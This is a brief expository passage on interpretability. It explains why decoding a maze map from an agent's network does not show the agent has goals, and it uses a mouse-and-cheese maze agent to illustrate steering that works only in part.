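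Decoding a map of the maze from an agent's network does not show that the agent has a goal. The simulated learner that goes west from habit could contain an accurate map, and so could the one that goes west to get pellets. Changing the map might redirect both. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the network's representation of the pellets' value, but not of their location, and see whether the agent still goes west.

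A representation that passed this test might still control only part of the agent's behavior. The mouse sometimes followed the altered cheese signal and sometimes went to the corner regardless. A researcher who had found only the cheese channels could have predicted many of its choices but been wrong about where it would go when the cheese was far away.
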